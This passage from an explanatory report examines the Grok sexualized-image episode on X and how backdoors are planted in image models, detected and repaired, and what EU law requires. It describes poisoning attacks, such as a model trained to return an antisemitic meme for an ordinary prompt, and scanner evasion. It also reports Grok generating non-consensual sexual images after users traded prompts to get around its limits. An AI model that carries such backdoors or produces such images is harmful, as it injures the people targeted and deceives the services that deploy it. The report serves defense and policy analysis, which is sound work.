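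| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Material examined | 525,000 images | 20,000 images, chosen at random | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | People in "minimal attire" |
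| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | More than 3 million | None |

The definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 65%, since the lower figure leaves out men and children. The tools may explain some of the rest. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their article links to OpenAI's moderation service, which was probably the second model. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, that service missed most sexual images but was almost always right about the ones it flagged, so a count based on it would tend to be too low. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative.

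The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on 101 images, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material. That is a legal category, and the center's count doesn't establish that the images belong to it, because the center's definition of a sexualized image includes swimwear.

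None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the original photos or prompts, or determine who had consented. The total would include images people requested of themselves, as Musk may have done. But many people clearly had not consented. On January 5, one woman wrote about an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." According to Conger and colleagues, the targets included musicians, actresses and influencers as well as everyday users.

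AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in the images were women, and that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger according to Google's Gemini. It also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

Other tools could already make such images, but experts consulted by Conger and colleagues said Grok differed in its scale and in doing everything in public. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's account also published each image as it made it, which removed the step that Wu and colleagues thought passive harm requires. The problem on X extends beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post on the platform that invites readers to see a neighbor without clothes. Marsh, who leads technical research at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked the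 organization's work on the problem.

### How X and the authorities responded

On January 8, X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it said that no users, paying or not, could ask the Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most such requests, but Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

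Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by late January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), wrote to X on January 5 and opened a formal case a week later. It welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no finding against X so far, and Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

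The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved at the start of December. Vergnolle, who has studied the case, points out that none of the three annual reports X had filed on the risks of its service mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". X has been fined under the same law, but for other matters. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* records a fine of 120 million euros in December 2025, before the Grok investigation. It records only one other fine since the law took effect, against the shopping site Temu.

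A separate EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on December 2, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta on the same day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

In the United States, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection law (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). The two sides disagree about who is to blame when a user asks for a harmful image and gets it. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says that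 it promptly tightened protections and reports offenders to the police.

HeadTopics' *Sexual images from Elon Musk's Grok chatbot harmed consumers, AGs argue*, a longer version of the same story, gives more detail on Virginia's case. Jones alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent", and that users openly traded prompts for getting around its limits. If so, plain requests and reworded ones both played a part. Jones also argues that restricting the feature to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

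Even without a ruling, it is fairly clear that many of these requests named what the user wanted in ordinary words that a text filter could have detected. A request for a photo of a kippah contains no such words.

### PoisonGPT was a demonstration

The studies, news reports and regulators' documents cited so far contain no confirmed case of someone poisoning an image model to harm its users. Wu and colleagues cite what they call a "real-world incident", in which a maliciously modified language model, known as PoisonGPT, reached the public sharing site Hugging Face.

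Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool to prove where a model came from. In *PoisonGPT*, they explain that they took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it, so that it named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. The altered model answered as before on other subjects. They uploaded it under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter, and describe their article as "purely educational".

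Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the episode a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. The model's page carried a warning that the model was for research only and did not come from the real EleutherAI, but the page did not mention the false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders almost certainly knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. Huynh had an interest in playing down the consequences, but nobody has reported a victim.

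The model and the website were real, but the attackers were researchers who announced what they had done. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, includes the Vice article, so an entry there doesn't prove that an attack hurt anyone.

PoisonGPT does support the narrower claim that an altered model can sit on a public site and pass a standard test. Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and the models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. But a test of toxic language would be unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon landing, just as hostile prompts would not show what a model draws for "a photo of a cat". Hugging Face's head of communications conceded to Vice that current methods for evaluating models can miss critical parts of their behavior.

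Two years later, Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) stated that there had "yet to be a confirmed case" of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. Barracuda sells security products, so it would have reason to publicize such a case. Its statement dates from September 2025, however, and attackers have since used the same route to spread malware. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer, the security firm that investigated it, counted about 244,000 downloads but suspected that the attackers had inflated the number.

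The malicious part of that attack was a program that ran on the victim's computer, not a model's output. The attack still shows that criminals will imitate a trusted supplier on a model-sharing site and that developers will fall for it. But it is weak evidence of how many people would want to plant a hateful picture in a stranger's chat window, because such a picture, unlike stolen passwords, isn't worth money.

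### What the lack of known cases is worth

For an attack to become publicly known, a user has to recognize the image as harmful and report it. The service owner then has to reproduce it, work out that somebody planted it, and say so in public. An owner who gets as far as the last step has a reason to stop there, since the announcement would cost the service trust. Let *d* be the chance that an attack gets through every step. If *k* attacks have taken place, and each becomes known or stays hidden independently of the others, the chance that the public has heard of none is

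P(no known case) = (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If each of four steps (the report, the reproduction, the correct diagnosis and the announcement) happens half the time, then *d* is 1 in 16, and after 46 attacks there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody had heard of any of them. These numbers are invented, and the real *d* may be much lower, because some people run models on their own computers and have no service owner to report to.

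Researchers have also rarely looked for backdoors outside their own laboratories. Most tests of backdoor detectors use models that the researchers altered themselves. Liu and Zhang did scan popular adapters from public sharing sites, but they assumed all of them were harmless, so they would have counted any real backdoor among the 92 flagged adapters as a false alarm.

The absence of reported cases is more informative about some attacks than others. Wu and colleagues' attacker wants to hide the planted response from the service owner, but has to make the meme clear enough for the targeted users to recognize, so if the attack succeeds, people will have seen it. In the earlier example of a large service, two complaints a day add up to about 700 a year, all about the same kind of request. It is hard to believe that this could go on for long without anyone outside the service hearing of it. An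 attack on a small service or a rarely used phrase could go unnoticed for years, but fewer people would see the image.

Someone who wants Jewish people to see an antisemitic caricature can generate one by passive elicitation, or copy one from the web, and post it where they will see it. This is much easier than poisoning a model and waiting for a service owner to adopt it. Poisoning gives the image the authority of a trusted service and makes the attacker harder to trace, which may appeal to a few determined people. But the Grok case had thousands of participants because they only had to write a one-sentence prompt.

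A service that accepts requests from the public should put most of its effort into passive misuse, which has produced millions of images and real victims. Attacks planted in models have so far produced only demonstrations. Checking a downloaded model is still worthwhile, because passive misuse needs attention every day, while a model needs checking mainly when its owner installs or changes it. Screening a model with a detector such as BlackMirror takes about half an hour of a person's time, and even a small chance of showing a Jewish user an antisemitic caricature would justify that.

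## Preventing and removing a planted response

Several parties usually handle an image model before a user types a prompt. A developer trains it, someone else may fine-tune or compress it, a public site such as Hugging Face distributes it, and a service owner builds a product on it. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is one of these parties, so whoever handles the model next has to defend against the attack.

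### Cleaning the training images

Model makers who collect images from the web can clean them before training. *SemPurify* (2026) describes restoring each image with a text-to-image model, guided by tags and embeddings that record what the image shows. This is meant to destroy hidden trigger patterns while keeping the image's meaning.

A method that removes hidden patterns but keeps a picture's meaning would probably do little against the memes in Wu and colleagues' attack, which contain no hidden pattern. The harm is in what the picture shows, so the meme would remain. Checking that each picture matches its caption would catch more, but neither step helps when the model's maker is the attacker.

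### Where a model or adapter came from

A service owner choosing a model will want to know who made it and from what, but public sites often don't provide this information. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected 152,246 models from Hugging Face, including those with at least one "like" and the models they were built on. They could link only 39,942 of these (26%) to a named training dataset, even counting datasets named by a model's ancestors. Uploaders name the datasets themselves, so an attacker can name any dataset they like.

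Adapters are a larger part of the problem than complete models. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 Hugging Face survey in which LoRA adapters made up over 70% of 10,000 shared image models. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), people download adapters and use them immediately, without institutional review.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters. Only 21% came with a detailed record of their training. Another 45% came from a tool that records little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Among the adapters with detailed records, 22 combined a rare trigger word with another sign of a backdoor. This low count is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can falsify or omit the record.

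Africa and colleagues therefore examined the weights themselves. They were looking for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, which investigators often can't test by generating pictures because the pictures may be illegal. In a simplified form, the change that an adapter makes to a layer of the network is

Δ*W* = *γ* *w* *a*ᵀ

where *a* is the cue in the prompt that sets the adapter off, *w* is what the adapter then adds to the picture, and *γ* is the strength. Their method extracts the direction of *w* and ignores *a*, so choosing a different trigger word should not hide the adapter's subject.

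Researchers trained classifiers only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of faces as a stand-in for the illegal subject. The age classifier separated adapters trained on children, youths and adults with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. The subject was still partly recoverable when the adapter produced it only in response to a trigger.

A classifier trained on adapters that generate hateful memes might likewise recognize a planted meme, regardless of which everyday phrase triggers it. Nobody has tested this, and the classifier would recognize only the memes in its training set. Weight scans can also fail against an attacker who prepares for them. The survey of fine-tuning security reports that one such scanner, PEFTGuard, detected none of the adapters altered by CBA, an attack that merges a backdoor into an existing adapter.

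### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets the owner confirm who published a model. Google (2025) released the first stable version of a free signing library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The publisher then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a key or certificate tied to an identity. The owner repeats the calculation after downloading:

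accept the model only if the signature on the manifest is valid, the owner trusts the signer, and hash(file *i*) = listed hash *i* for every file

NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes NVIDIA and Google. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's site Kaggle has also built in the signing system. The coalition points out that a dishonest or hacked distribution site can't alter a signed model without invalidating its signature.

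Signing could also have helped against PoisonGPT, whose makers imitated EleutherAI with a name one letter different. They could not have produced EleutherAI's signature, but they could have validly signed the model under the imitation name. Signing would therefore have protected downloaders from this imitation only if EleutherAI signed its models and downloaders checked for its exact identity.

A signature doesn't show that a model is free of planted responses. Google's guarantee assumes "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", but in Wu and colleagues' scenario the attacker does the fine-tuning. The attacker would sign the finished model, which would then pass every check. The signature would give the owner an identity to trace, though the attacker might have opened an account just for this purpose.

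A publisher can sign further claims, such as which data and process produced a model or how it scored on a test. These claims are only as trustworthy as the person who signs them, unless someone else can repeat the work. Many people run compressed models, which need less memory than the originals. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, in a format used mainly for language models. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly from the original model.

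The main obstacle to recreating compressed models was missing records. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four repositories, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. An owner who gets such a match can be sure that nobody tampered with the model during compression. But if the original was already poisoned, compression without tampering would reproduce the poison and the check would still pass.

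### Fine-tuning on something else

Many owners fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, which might remove a planted response. Wu and colleagues tested this on a model that returned the Happy Merchant for "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned it on ten pictures to draw a character resembling Lightning McQueen, from the film *Cars*, when asked for a cartoon car.

Fine-tuning taught the model the new character, but its pictures for the cat prompt were still more than 75% similar to the meme, compared with about 81% for the same attack before this fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not fully remove the risk.

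The result fits how the planted response spreads. Fine-tuning mainly affects prompts close to the ones it uses, and a cartoon car is far from a cat. In another of their tests, adding clean pictures of cartoon cars to the poisoning data had failed to protect even the dog prompt. The fine-tuning test therefore shows that unrelated fine-tuning can't be relied on, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning on real cats would do, which is the more obvious remedy once the owner knows the prompt. It also covered only one meme and one small set of pictures.

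Chen and colleagues got a similar result with their backdoor keyed to meaning, which still worked more than 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. They also tried pruning, which deletes part of the network in the hope of deleting the backdoor with it. Removing up to 30% of the network left the backdoor more than 97% effective, and heavier pruning suppressed it but spoiled the images.

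### Methods built to remove backdoors

Finding a trigger doesn't remove it. NDDL, the detector from Li and colleagues, identifies suspicious words and leaves the repair to the owner. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, combine detection with repair. Their detector watches how much the network's noise predictions change from one denoising step to the next, and reports both a suspicious prompt and the steps at which something went wrong. The repair then has three stages:

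1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the suspicious prompt, adding scenes or objects but keeping the original words, so that any trigger stays in place.
2. The suspect model and a second, reference model each draw a picture for every version, which gives pairs of planted and normal pictures.
3. The owner retrains the suspect model on these pairs, only at the denoising steps where the planted response appears.

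The retraining minimizes

‖ predicted noise for the normal picture − added noise ‖² + *λ* × cos( predicted noise for the normal picture, predicted noise for the planted picture )

The first term teaches the model to draw the normal picture for that prompt. The second makes the model's predictions for the two pictures differ, which disrupts the generation of the planted one. The number *λ* sets the weight of the second term.

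Wang and colleagues compared this repair with two earlier methods, UCE and REFACT, which edit what the model associates with a given word or phrase. The table shows how often each of four backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked. The last row shows how much pictures for clean prompts differ from those of an unaltered model, so lower is better.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Backdoor Sentinel | UCE | REFACT |
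|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one added token | 100% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| BadT2I, added sentence | 100% | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 0.6% | 37.3% |
| Backdoor taught with DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 91.4% | 81.7% |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 23.2% | 48.5% |
| Average FID on clean prompts | 42.89 before | 42.40 | 90.21 | 43.02 |

Backdoor Sentinel was the only method that worked on all four backdoors, and the repair took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The average FID understates the damage to ordinary pictures, because FID on clean prompts rose by 4 to 8 points for three of the backdoors but fell by almost 20 for the fourth, whose altered model already produced poor pictures before the repair.

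Wang and colleagues did not test the repair on a model altered as Wu and colleagues describe. The method suits that case in one respect, because the owner wants the model to generate cats again. UCE redirects the trigger phrase to an empty prompt, so if the phrase is "a photo of a cat", the model would lose both the meme and the cat. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) uses a model's own response to the prompt without the trigger as the example to copy. That works when the trigger is added to an ordinary request, but when the whole request is the trigger, there is no clean version to copy.

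Backdoor Sentinel's detector needs a record of the model's noise predictions and about 500 clean samples, and it classified only about 75% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. The repair needs a reference model without the same planted response, which an owner could check by looking at a few of that model's pictures of cats. The repair also assumes that longer prompts still trigger the planted response, which Wu and colleagues did not test. If adding a sofa to the scene made the meme disappear, the "planted" pictures would show ordinary cats, and the second term would train the model away from drawing them properly.

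An owner who downloaded a standard model can delete it and get a new copy from the original developer, which is often simpler than repairing it. Repair makes sense when the model has abilities the owner would lose by replacing it, such as a style learned from private data.

### Checks while the service is running

Wu and colleagues advise owners to use a vision-language model to compare each finished picture with a list of hateful memes, or to train a classifier on such memes. In the first approach, the service withholds a picture if

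cos( *E*(picture), *E*(meme concept) ) > *τ* for any concept on the list

where *E* is the encoder and *τ* is the owner's threshold. The encoder places pictures and words in the same space, so the owner can add a new meme by describing it, without retraining anything. Each comparison is also quick.

This check misses new symbols until somebody adds them to the list. Updating the list is hard because, for example, blocking every inverted red triangle would also block many road signs. Exact matching against a database of known images is weaker still. Africa and colleagues note that it can't flag newly generated pictures, and a poisoned model draws a slightly different picture each time.

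Comparing the picture with the prompt can catch an unlisted symbol, but not a meme that resembles what the user asked for. A service could generate a replacement whenever the match is poor. If the second and third pictures also match poorly, the owner has a strong reason to examine the prompt. This check cannot catch a hateful picture that the user requested, because the picture matches the prompt.

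Users can report what both checks miss. Wu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on the reported prompt with correct pictures. They say this would effectively prevent the image from returning, but they report no test of it.

The closest evidence is less encouraging. When Wang and colleagues tested their repair with only its first term, which amounts to training on normal pictures for the affected prompt, the backdoors still worked 39.2% of the time on average. They trained for only 50 steps, and longer training might do better, but an owner should still try the prompt many times, in several wordings, before trusting the repair.

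The attacker may also have planted responses to other phrases, and repairing the response to the cat prompt could leave those in place. One confirmed report is therefore a reason to retest the whole model or replace it. That test should also include hostile prompts, since fine-tuning on harmless pictures can weaken a model's other protections.

### What the rules require

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, and the ways to reduce them. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* describes it as voluntary guidance for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI.

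The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A downloaded image model with a planted meme fits the description of model poisoning well.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, however, mainly those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. A public image-generation service would not normally be one of them. The Act also imposes cybersecurity duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than Stable Diffusion's training used.

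The poisoning provision does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and extended the deadlines. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, and the law withdrew nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the reference site euaiact.com.

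The same law added two bans, which start on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A planted nude image of a recognizable person might fall under the first ban, but a planted antisemitic caricature would fall under neither.

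### Who answers for a poisoned model

The attacker bears the most blame but is usually the hardest to find. That leaves the service owner, who did not know about the planted response, and the site that distributed the model.

Under the AI Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is the system's provider, even if another firm developed it for the company. A regulator would therefore approach that company, but the Act requires it to guard against poisoning only if the system is high-risk. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers. The article exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so someone who uploads a free adapter may have no obligations to the provider under it.

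The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to a victim. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A company that builds a free open-source component into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that component, even if it did not know about the defect. But the victim must show one of the kinds of damage the directive lists, such as medically recognized psychological harm. Most people shocked or insulted by a hateful picture could not show that, so the harm Wu and colleagues describe would usually go uncompensated.

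A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. No court has applied this defense to a poisoned image model. A company would have trouble using it if typing a common phrase once would have revealed the meme. It would have a better argument if the phrase was rare and the detectors available then had never been tested on that kind of attack.

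None of these rules states which checks are enough for an ordinary image service. The coalition's paper on signing makes the company that uses a model responsible for ensuring that the finished system meets governance standards. It also says that a company that modifies a model becomes a producer, with its own duty to document the changes. This industry advice has no legal force, but the division of labor is reasonable because the service's owner can still test the model before launch and earns money from it. An owner who took a model from an unknown account and never tested it with ordinary prompts would have a poor excuse, whatever the law requires.
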